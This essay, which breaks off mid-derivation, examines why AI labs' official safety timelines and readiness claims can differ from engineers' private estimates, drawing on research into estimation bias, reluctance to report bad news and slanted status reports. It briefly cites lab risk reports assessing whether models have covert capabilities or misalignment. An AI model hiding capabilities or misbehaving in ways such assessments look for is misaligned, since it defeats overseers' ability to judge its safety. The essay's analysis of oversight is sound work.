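# The Gap Between Official Plans and What Engineers Privately Believe at AI Labs

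## Plans, estimates and promises at AI labs

In its February 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 staff members it had surveyed believed its model Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automating entry-level research, although five had first answered otherwise, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models and reviews what labs publish about the risks.

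AI labs regularly give dates by which they mean to finish safety and security work. They also make readiness claims, meaning statements that a model is safe enough to use or release, and promise to hold back or stop if the risks grow. Outsiders can check very little of this, since the models, the test results and the people who ran the tests are all inside the company. Some of those people are more pessimistic than the company's published statements. That alone doesn't show that anyone lied. Many large technical projects have an official date that differs from the one the people doing the work expect. How to judge the difference depends largely on whether the official date was meant as a plan, an estimate or a promise.

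### Target, estimate and commitment

In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, Steve McConnell distinguishes between estimates, targets and commitments. An estimate is a forecast of how long a project will take or how much it will cost. A target is something the business wants, such as a version ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver defined functions, at a specific level of quality, by a certain date. A commitment may be bolder or more cautious than the estimate, but McConnell says nobody should assume the two are equal. Executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan for hitting a target they have already picked.

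"Estimate" and "commitment" have slightly broader meanings at an AI lab. An estimate may be of a date or of a probability, such as the chance that a model could help someone build a weapon. A commitment may be a promise to act in a stated way, such as withholding a model until certain safeguards work.

*Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, by Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, followed 32 projects at one Norwegian software company over two years and asked the person responsible for each to record the most likely effort. Only 6 of the 32 clearly did so. Another 17 recorded something closer to a plan or a price, typically with a risk buffer added, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining 9. Projects with a plain "most likely" figure overran it by 11% on average, while those with a buffered figure took 8% less effort than recorded. With the buffers removed, the second group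 also overran by about 10%. The sample is small and comes from a single company, but it shows how a difference in what people mean by "estimate" can look like a difference in forecasting skill.

Two of the same researchers had earlier surveyed Norwegian software companies and found that government projects deviated more from their most likely estimates than private ones did. Norway's largest morning newspaper reported this on its front page as yearly overruns of 6 billion kroner, and members of parliament cited the research as evidence of wasted public money. But the survey had not measured budget overruns, which may have been much smaller because budgets typically include a buffer. Anyone who treats every missed date at an AI lab as a broken promise risks the same mistake.

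An estimate can turn into a commitment in one meeting. *Buying time in software development* (Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a planning session at a Brazilian company where a team leader added up the figures for a task, got nine days, and wondered aloud whether nine days was defensible. In response, the tester cut his part from four days to three, and the leader announced that eight could be defended. Nobody had learned anything new about the task. The same leader told the researchers that a customer who hears "around fifteen days" will assume exactly fifteen. Some leaders instead added days before speaking to the customer and hid the extra time from their developers, so an official date can also be later than the engineer's own estimate.

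Suppose a lab sets a target of releasing a model on June 1, the week of a big industry conference. A manager asks the engineer who runs the safety tests whether the date works, and she gives a 20% chance of finishing by June 1, 50% by July 1 and 90% by August 15. Her answer is an estimate, and a fairly informative one because it includes probabilities. Jørgensen recommends labelling such figures by their probability, so June 1 would be her P20 date. The project spreadsheet has room for only one date under "estimated completion", and the manager enters June 1. A vice-president reads the spreadsheet and tells a reporter that the company estimates a release in early June. Then someone in sales writes June 1 into a contract.

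The date stayed the same, but people treated it first as a wish, then as a forecast, and finally as a promise. By the engineer's figures, the lab had only a one-in-five chance of keeping that promise if it did all the testing. McConnell's advice for such cases, collected in O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, is to ask whether a single date is an estimate or really a target, and how probable it is, but nobody at the invented lab did.

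The lab might still release on June 1. Grimstad and colleagues recall a project with an immovable deadline, where one of them was the solution architect. The work slipped by two weeks, but the team delivered every function on time and on budget by reducing the testing. By luck, only minor failures followed. An outsider comparing the plan with the result would have thought the forecast accurate. This is worrying for a safety schedule, because a lab can keep its release date by cutting the safety work that the date was meant to allow time for.

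### What the labs publish, and who signs it

The broadest of these documents is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework usually defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and parts of Californian, New York and EU law can be traced back to these policies.

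Company leaders and boards, rather than the engineers who run the tests, make the final decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

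A system card is released with a particular model and reports how the lab tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 starts with the model's capabilities, then covers tests of its safeguards, honesty and effect on users' wellbeing, and an alignment assessment of whether the model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI also publishes safety findings with each frontier release, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the steps behind them. The Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

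Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones together. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues through numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also has a section on how the assessment could be wrong. The claims are estimates, expressed in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" rather than numbers. The company's subject-matter experts draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the trust then receive the report along with the internal criticism. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. At least 200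 employees also receive the unredacted text and could notice if the public version gave a different impression.

These documents rely heavily on staff judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that it had become harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When tests no longer settle the question, employees' private beliefs become part of the evidence for the readiness claim.

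Anthropic publishes its dated safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sometimes gives an estimate alongside a target. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves one goal from February 2026, which was to build an internal method that would find holes in Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target was January 1, 2027, and the estimate was "moderate confidence", because this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict. The framework describes such goals as "not hard commitments", though Anthropic promises to grade itself openly on them and to try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them.

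A lab may publish a date it is only moderately sure of in order to create urgency. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one purpose was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers move with urgency. A date set for this purpose may be deliberately earlier than anyone's estimate, so an engineer who privately expects to miss it has not shown that the company lied. But readers can't rely heavily on such a date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes a similar complaint about the whole framework. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, he writes, so "the central principle is trust".

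### Late, or dangerous?

Pessimists inside a lab may be worried about different things. A schedule warning is an insider's view that work, including safety work, will finish later than planned. A danger warning is an insider's view that a system is more capable, or less safe, than the lab has officially stated. The engineer who doubts June 1 is giving a schedule warning. A colleague who thinks the model can already do something the risk report rules out would be giving a danger warning, even if every test finishes on time.

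In most software projects fast progress is simply good news. At an AI lab the same engineer can be cheerful about the product and gloomy about safety for a single reason, which is that safeguards have to be ready before the abilities they guard against. What counts is the margin between two dates:

*margin = date the capability arrives − date the safeguard is ready*

Suppose a lab plans for a capability to arrive in December and the matching safeguard to be ready in September, three months earlier. An engineer who agrees with the safeguard date but expects the capability in June expects the lab to have the capability for three months without the safeguard. She thinks the safety team is on schedule, and the gap comes entirely from her earlier date for the capability.

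In October 2026 Anthropic thought it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It expected to have met most of its safety goals by then, but its broadest programme of security improvements has a target date of July 1, 2027, which could be after such systems arrive. In May the company had also published its own doubts that isolated computer networks, one of the strongest protections it was studying, were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

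One objection is that AI that speeds up research should also speed up safety work, and sometimes it does. Anthropic met its goal for finding holes in safeguards almost three months early, using an automated system that took 24 to 48 hours where outside testers had taken weeks to months. It is much less clear that AI would also speed up guarding a datacenter or getting several departments to change how they work.

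### Four sources of a gap

When an engineer disagrees with what a lab has published, the most ordinary explanation is honest error. Either the people who made the official estimate believed it and got it wrong, or the engineer is mistaken.

Softened reporting is harder to see from outside. Each person who passes on bad news softens it a little, until the executive who signs the statement sincerely believes a milder version. The Brazilian team's eight days are a small example. A later paper from Matsubara's group, *Moving on from the software engineers' gambit* (2023), compares engineers who give up a technically sound estimate under pressure to chess players sacrificing a piece.

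Deliberate misstatement requires someone to know the real estimate and publish a different one as the company's belief. Sometimes, leadership has instead heard a real disagreement and overruled it. OpenAI's framework expressly allows leadership to reject an advisory group's recommendations, so this presumably happens occasionally.

Of these, only deliberate misstatement shows that a company is dishonest. When reporting is softened, executives may be sincere, but their statements are weaker evidence because they don't know what the engineers know. If managers caused the softening by punishing bad news, those managers deserve the blame. Honest error should somewhat reduce a company's reputation for accuracy, and reduce it more if the errors keep going in the same direction and nobody corrects for them. An overruled warning need not count against the company, since someone has to decide when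 experts disagree, and the expert who was overruled may have been wrong. It does become discreditable if the company then says "our staff believe the risk is low", which misrepresents their disagreement even if the risk is in fact low.

All four can look the same from outside, with a published claim and an employee who contradicts it. Telling them apart requires finding out what the person who signed the claim knew at the time, and a leaked opinion from someone three levels below that person rarely settles that.

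Private opinions can also be wrong. METR doubted that the employees in Anthropic's survey were calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work, and it was even more sceptical of their judgements about models they had barely used. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate but agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because the public had by then used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

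## Why engineers' own estimates are often wrong

The best-known reason engineers' own estimates can be wrong is the planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People confidently expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky thought this happens because people concentrate on the details of the current job, such as who will do what, and neglect how long similar jobs took.

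In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian psychology students to predict as accurately as they could when they would hand in their honours theses. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their best estimates averaged 34 days, but they took 56 on average, according to the course coordinator's records. Only 30% finished by their best-estimate date. The worst-case predictions averaged 49 days, and slightly more than half of the students missed even those. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't handed anything in two semesters later, so they understate the delays.

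The students' predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, so those who expected to take longer generally did. An engineer's dates can be much too early and still be a good guide to which of several jobs will finish last.

The students might have been trying to look good, so in a second study Buehler and colleagues told some participants that the researchers would check their predictions. Those participants were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, people said they were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, and they finished 37% of them on time. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about problems they had met before.

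Reminding people of past work doesn't help much by itself. In a fourth study, students who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished were still too optimistic about a new assignment. The optimism disappeared only when they also had to describe how the new one could end up finishing at their usual time. Even then, the typical error was as large as before, because the predictions were now too late about as often as too early. Reference-class forecasting connects past experience to a new estimate more systematically, by starting from the record of similar finished projects.

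Some later research is more favorable to forecasters. Thomas, in a doctoral thesis on time estimates, found that people who had already done all or much of a task predicted its length more accurately, which suggests that they do use their experience. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, reviewed the research and found no general optimism across tasks. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or even too pessimistic. Among projects of at least 100 work hours, however, the median overrun was about 20%. Larger projects have more parts to forget and more that can go wrong. Most of the safety work that AI labs set dates for presumably takes well over 100 hours.

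Wanting to finish quickly can make estimates more optimistic. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people who could earn money by being among the fastest at folding paper figures predicted shorter times than an unpaid group, but took about as long.

### Estimates that start from someone else's number

Engineers often make estimates after a manager or customer has mentioned a figure, and their estimates move towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it happens even when the figure contains no information.

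In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report, software professionals estimated the same piece of work after reading different customer expectations, or none. The median estimate was 160 hours with no expectation, 300 when the customer expected 800 hours, 100 when the customer expected 40, and 60 when the customer expected an absurd four. The researchers had told everyone to disregard the customer's figure. In a similar experiment, participants said the customer had influenced them little or not at all.

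Warning people about anchoring doesn't remove its effect. At one seminar, professionals had just heard a talk about anchoring, and the researchers told them that the next question was meant to mislead them. Those asked whether they had written more than one line of code per hour on their last project then estimated about 12 lines per hour, while those asked whether they had written fewer than 200 estimated about 35.

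Engineers' estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours the work needed. A manager who asks "what can you get done by June 1?" is therefore likely to get a more optimistic answer than one who asks "when will the testing be finished?"

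The effect seems to be weaker outside the laboratory. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, reviews a field experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. A short deadline had the strongest effect. Companies told that the work should be complete within three weeks of starting gave lower effort estimates, although a rush normally takes more hours because it requires more people and more coordination.

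A weaker effect can still be expensive. A Norwegian public agency told bidders that its initial budget for a software project was €25 million, and the bids came in close to that. The real cost was about €80 million. The agency cancelled the project, but later restarted the work and delivered a good system.

Staff at an AI lab who have seen the launch date can't give a fully independent opinion of it. If forty engineers think June 1 is feasible after seeing June 1 on a slide, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. An engineer who saw the same slide and still says July might have said August if she hadn't seen a date.

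### Ten tasks in a row, five teams side by side

An engineer can also judge every task correctly and still underestimate the project, because overruns can be much larger than savings. A ten-day task can finish at most ten days early, but it can easily run thirty days late.

Suppose a safety project consists of ten tasks that have to follow one another, each with a median of 10 days, so that it is as likely to take longer as to take less. Let the durations follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow outcomes, with a spread (sigma) of 0.8. About two thirds of the time, such a task takes between 4.5 and 22 days. The planner writes down 10 days for each task and gets a plan of 100 days. But the slow tasks lose more time than the fast ones save, which makes the mean higher than the median:

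*mean of one task = 10 × e^(0.8² ÷ 2) ≈ 13.8 days*

*mean of ten tasks ≈ 138 days*

If the tasks vary independently, the project has only about a one-in-six chance of finishing within 100 days, even though no single task's estimate was optimistic. It has an 80% chance of finishing by around day 168. If the planner had instead used the most likely duration of each task, which is a little over 5 days under these assumptions, the plan would have come to 53 days. The result depends on the spread. With a sigma of 0.4, the mean would be only 108 days.

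Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a real project with records for 443 tasks. The team overestimated the time for more tasks (215) than it underestimated (196), yet the tasks took 3,130 hours in total, 15% more than the predicted 2,723.

Work done in parallel has a different problem. Suppose a model can't be released until five teams have finished, say those responsible for capability tests, safeguards, security, outside testing and documentation. Each team has an 80% chance of being ready on June 1. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready is:

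*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33*

Suppose a release needs five teams to finish on time, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. Every team leader can truthfully tell the vice-president "we'll probably make it", but the release will probably be late. If the teams' delays are independent, the chance that all five finish on time is about 33%, and each team would need a chance of about 96% to bring the overall chance to 80%. In practice, teams at one company share some causes of delay, such as a training run that finishes late. This raises the overall chance, but it could reach 80% only if all five teams always succeeded or failed together. An engineer on one team may be perfectly calibrated about her own work and still not know the overall chance, which someone who sees all five estimates could work out in a minute.

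### The rare enormous overrun

Records of finished projects have the same long tail. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared the budgets and results of 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six was what they call a black swan, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. Those projects account for more than the whole average cost overrun, so the others must have averaged slightly under budget. One black swan was a new computer system at the clothing company Levi Strauss. Its proposed budget was less than $5 million, and it led to a $192.5 million charge against the company's earnings.

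Cost overruns and delays don't always go together. In public-sector data from *Overspend?* (2013), the typical project came in exactly on budget but took 24% longer than planned.

Some published figures for project overruns are much too high to be typical. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of projects ran over, by 30–40% on average. A widely quoted report from the consultancy Standish Group had put the average cost overrun at 89%.

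These percentages don't transfer directly to AI safety work, because public agencies ran 92% of Flyvbjerg and Budzier's projects and probably few were open-ended research. They are more useful for showing how personal experience can mislead. If one project in six goes badly wrong, an engineer who has worked on six has about a one-in-three chance of never having seen it happen, so she may underestimate the risk even if she remembers her projects accurately.

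### Why the chosen plan is usually too short

Suppose five teams each estimate a job that will take 100 days. Their errors are random, with a standard deviation of 20 days, and are as likely to be high as low. If a manager picks the shortest estimate, it will be about 77 days on average, so the job will overrun by about 23 days. Although no team was biased, the manager caused the overrun by choosing the estimate most likely to be far too low.

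Economists call this the winner's curse. For some typical software contracts with five to ten bidders, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest adding about 15% to an estimate to correct for it. Ignorance can make it worse, since people who know little about a job may not see how much work it involves. In a study of 35 companies bidding for one software project, those that had taken part in a preliminary study bid about 70% more than those that knew less. A low estimate can also come from skill. When the researchers hired seven companies to build the same system, the company whose time estimate was only 18% of the median was the most competent and finished on time.

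Safety plans at AI labs compete for staff, computing power and approval, though usually not by auction, and a plan that fits before the launch has an obvious advantage over one that doesn't. Similar competition may explain why 31 large Norwegian road projects cost, on average, no more than the budgets set when they started, but 53% more than the figures parliament saw when deciding whether to build them. Favoring projects with low estimates would produce this pattern, but so would officials deliberately giving parliament low figures, and the averages don't show which happened.

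Outsiders can also be misled by pessimists. If a hundred employees make honest estimates with random errors, and only the one with the latest date talks to a journalist, that date is probably too late.

### What developers believed about AI tools

Engineers can also misjudge work they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial, run in early 2025, that tested whether AI tools made programmers faster. Researchers at METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which of the 246 tasks the developers could use AI for.

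The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after doing the work, they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Outside experts did worse, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. As with the theses, the forecasts still indicated which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

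The slowdown is now a historical result, measured with tools from the first half of 2025 and developers who knew large, mature codebases extremely well. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

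METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much more.

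Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The same people's median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. It recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about these gains instead of the people doing the work.

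### How much weight a private estimate deserves

Engineers on large projects usually underestimate how long their work will take. So if an engineer has planned her work in detail, knows the launch date and still expects to miss it, the work will probably be late, perhaps later than she thinks. Her warning is good evidence that the schedule is too short, but much weaker evidence for any particular new date.

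Engineers' warnings about other people's work deserve less trust than warnings about their own. Buehler and colleagues found in their final study that observers overestimated how long someone else would take to finish a task. An engineer who says the security team will miss its deadline may be making the same mistake, particularly if she doesn't know that team's plans.

According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, the best signs of a reliable forecaster are highly relevant experience and a record of accurate forecasts, though neither is very good. General years in the field and confidence in a particular estimate are of little use. They also found that people often predict their own work at least as well as outsiders do, but are worse at judging how uncertain the prediction is. In one study, software developers remained strongly overconfident even when they had information about their past errors,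 while colleagues with the same information were much more realistic. So it makes sense to start from the engineer's date and have someone else set the range around it.

An engineer's estimate should usually be more accurate than the official plan when she has done very similar work before and the plan's date was chosen to suit a conference or a customer, or taken from the shortest of several proposals. Her estimate should also be more accurate than a plan that only adds up the most likely length of each task. The plan deserves more trust if the people who made it used records of finished projects and added a buffer, or if the result depends on several teams and she knows only one of them.

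Research on late theses and software projects can't show whether staff tend to overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a model is, so warnings about danger need separate treatment. Given the results of the METR trial, an engineer's feeling that a new model could replace her team is weak evidence, even if she is right. But if she has watched the model complete a task that, according to the risk report, it can't do, and colleagues can repeat the test, her seniority and forecasting record hardly matter.

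## How bad news is softened or ignored on its way up

Even an engineer with a repeatable test result has to get it to the people who sign the risk report, and she may not work directly for any of them. She tells her team lead, who tells a manager, who tells a director. At each step someone has to bring unwelcome news to a person with more power.

People are reluctant to pass on bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the mum effect in 1970, because people keep mum about unpleasant messages. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as the messenger's history with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for speaking. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) notes that many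 later studies found the same.

Reluctance to pass on bad news has also appeared among strangers. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, left apparently lost postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People returned more of the cards that carried good news for the recipient, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had little to fear from the recipients, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation.

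People may soften bad news partly out of sympathy. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked American students to imagine glimpsing the exam score of a close friend who needed to pass to graduate on time. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of being blamed did. Fear of blame presumably matters more at work, where the listener is an executive rather than a close friend. But staff may still soften news for a kind and popular manager to spare the manager's feelings.

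### Role-play experiments on software projects

From 2001 onward, researchers tested the mum effect on software projects by giving people a story about a troubled project and asking what they would do. Most of these experiments are based on the assumption that people first judge whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether it is their own responsibility, and that this affects how willing they are to speak.

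Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage would follow if nobody spoke up and how much wrongdoing participants had seen on the project. They measured how reluctant participants were to report the problem inside and outside the organization. According to Park, their model explained 24% of the variation in willingness to report.

Tan and colleagues (2003) ran matching experiments in the United States and Singapore. They varied whether the company tended to reward or punish people who brought bad news, and whether an employee could expect to hide the problem. The Americans responded more strongly to reward or punishment, and the Singaporeans to whether the problem could be hidden.

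*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) is mainly about blame. The researchers asked students to imagine finding major defects in software that their company had promised to a customer. Some students were told the defects were in their own part of the software, and others that they were in a part written by an outside supplier. Delivery was either one month or twelve months away. In the story, anyone responsible for a delay could lose their job. The researchers had answers from 159 students after excluding 33 people who failed the checks or didn't finish.

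Students were more willing to report the defects when they could show that the supplier was at fault. A close deadline helped only indirectly, by making them more likely to think that someone ought to tell the boss and that it was their own duty. Park's dissertation gives the strength of each link as a standardized coefficient, which is the change in one variable, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the paths together gives the total effects:

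*being able to show it wasn't your fault: 0.16 + (0.35 × 0.61 × 0.49) ≈ 0.26*

*urgency: (0.22 × 0.61 + 0.12) × 0.49 ≈ 0.12*

Blame therefore mattered about twice as much as urgency. Engineers' warnings about their own work deserve the most trust, but they are also the most likely to get the engineers blamed. At an AI lab, the team that built a safeguard would probably be slower to report that it doesn't work than a team whose job is to attack it.

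In another of Park's experiments, participants find a bug that could ruin either 99% of an investment program's users or one in a billion. People who thought the bug would do more harm to the public were considerably more willing to report it (a correlation of 0.57). Scores on a morality questionnaire were more weakly correlated with willingness to report (0.24). This is fairly good news for warnings about danger, since it suggests that people speak up more when they think the stakes are high.

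The same experiment also shows why readers shouldn't take the answers literally. Participants read that the boss disliked hearing about bugs, that the company had fired several people for reporting them, and that nobody would ever know if they kept quiet. Their average willingness to report was still about 5.5 out of 7. Real employees, who depend on their salaries, are unlikely to be so willing. Park acknowledges that the experiments measured intentions rather than behavior, and that a real employee has other options, such as working overtime to fix the defect before anyone notices. Most of the participants whose ages and jobs Park reports were students in their early twenties. The experiments are better evidence of what affects people's willingness to report than of how often they do it.

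Even some of the links between the steps are uncertain. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. As before, people who thought someone ought to report the bad news felt more responsible for doing so, though only when the report would stay inside the organization. But the people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original result. Seeing wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible people felt, and seeing a greater risk didn't reliably make them think anyone ought to report it. Petter and colleagues suggest that well-known company scandals, and the laws that followed, may have changed people's attitudes. Whatever the reason, a lab can't assume that an engineer who feels responsible for safety will tell her boss about a problem.

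### How often status reports are biased

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) estimated that project managers bias 60% of their status reports on high-risk projects, and that they are twice as likely to make the project look better as to make it look worse. This rough estimate drew on a simulation, the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers who described their own reporting. Keil, Smith and colleagues, who review the estimate in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), say that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

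An unbiased report can still be wrong. Snow and Keil (2002), in *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, call a manager's failure to see the true state of a project "error", the slanting of what the manager does see "bias", and the combined effect "distortion". Suppose safety testing will really finish on August 15. The engineers, with the usual optimism about their own work, expect July 15, and their manager reports July 1. The executive then expects the work about six weeks too early. Two of those weeks come from the manager's bias, and the other month comes from error, which investigators would miss if they looked only for dishonesty.

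A project manager's relationship with the executive above them affects how much the manager slants reports. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers and found that the executive's power, how well the executive communicated and how much the manager trusted the executive all directly affected slanting. The executive's knowledge of software development and whether the two worked for the same organization had indirect effects. Optimistic slanting made the reports worse, and projects with better reports tended to perform better. The survey covered only managers, though, and a manager whose project went badly may remember the executive as less trustworthy than they seemed at the time.

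Putting a very senior person in charge of an important project can therefore backfire. According to Carrier Management's summary of a review of 14 studies by several of the same researchers, subordinates are less inclined to report accurately when they see the project leader as more powerful. The project's importance may have a similar effect. In *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information-systems professionals working with government agencies, respondents were more likely to slant their reports on projects that were large, important or poorly controlled. The launch of a leading AI model is both large and important.

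Auditors sometimes make slanted reporting worse. Keil and colleagues studied nine software projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money. They conducted 118 interviews with managers, technical staff, users, contractors and board members. Some project teams thought the auditors' questions were unfair and added nothing, so they became defensive in their reports. The auditors concluded that these teams were either deceptive or incompetent and scrutinized them harder, which made the teams more defensive. This happened on only some of the nine projects, and the study doesn't show whether reports would have been more honest without an audit.

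### Four people between the engineer and the chief executive

Small amounts of softening add up. Suppose a warning has to pass through a team lead, a manager, a director and a vice-president before it reaches the chief executive, and each of the four passes it on intact with a probability of 0.8. The chance that it arrives intact is:

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41*

A warning usually gets lost or weakened on its way up, even though each of the four people who relay it usually passes on bad news. At the hypothetical lab, the engineer gave her safety tests a 20% chance of finishing by June 1. Her team lead might write that June 1 is at risk. The manager then changes this to "tight but achievable", the director changes it to "on track, with some risk", and the vice-president shows a green dot on a slide.

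Bad news can also be softened a little at each step. If each of the four lowers the stated risk by a fifth, an engineer's estimate of a 50% chance of a serious problem reaches the chief executive as about 20%.

An executive who hears no warning at all learns surprisingly little. Suppose that 30% of similar models have a serious safety problem, that an engineer always notices it and reports it, and that nobody raises false alarms. Suppose also that a warning which doesn't arrive intact doesn't arrive at all. If the chief executive hears nothing, the chance of a serious problem is still:

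*(0.3 × 0.59) ÷ (0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20*

The lack of reported concerns has lowered the estimated risk only from 30% to 20%. A chief executive who announces that no one has raised a serious concern may be telling the truth, but the announcement isn't strong evidence that the model is safe.

The 0.8 is made up, and the calculation assumes that the four people act independently, which they probably don't, because people at one company share a culture. If managers always passed warnings on at half of all companies, but did so only 60% of the time at the other half, the average at each step would still be 80%. Overall, though, 56% of warnings would now arrive intact, with 100% arriving at the first group of companies and 13% at the second. An industry average would therefore be a poor guide to any particular lab.

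### What a biased manager can credibly say

In the relay calculation, the chief executive believes whatever report arrives. A more careful executive knows that managers want their projects to look good, and allows for it. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased adviser can tell a listener who knows about the bias.

Let a model's true readiness be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager knows the number and the boss doesn't. The boss wants to believe the true value, but the manager wants the boss to believe a value that is 0.1 too high, perhaps to get the launch approved. Both have quadratic losses, which means that an error twice as large is four times as bad:

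*boss's loss = (belief − readiness)²*

*manager's loss = (belief − readiness − 0.1)²*

The manager can't credibly give an exact figure. If the boss took figures at face value, a manager who saw 0.5 would say 0.6. Once the boss learned to subtract 0.1, the manager would say 0.7, and exact figures would soon be useless to the boss.

A vaguer report can still be believable. Suppose the manager says only whether readiness is below or above some cutoff, *c*. On hearing "below", the boss's best guess is the middle of the lower range, *c* ÷ 2. On hearing "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*) ÷ 2. The manager will be honest on both sides of the cutoff only if, exactly at the cutoff, both reports are equally attractive. So the belief that the manager wants there, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between the boss's two guesses:

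*c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c) ÷ 4*

*c = 0.3*

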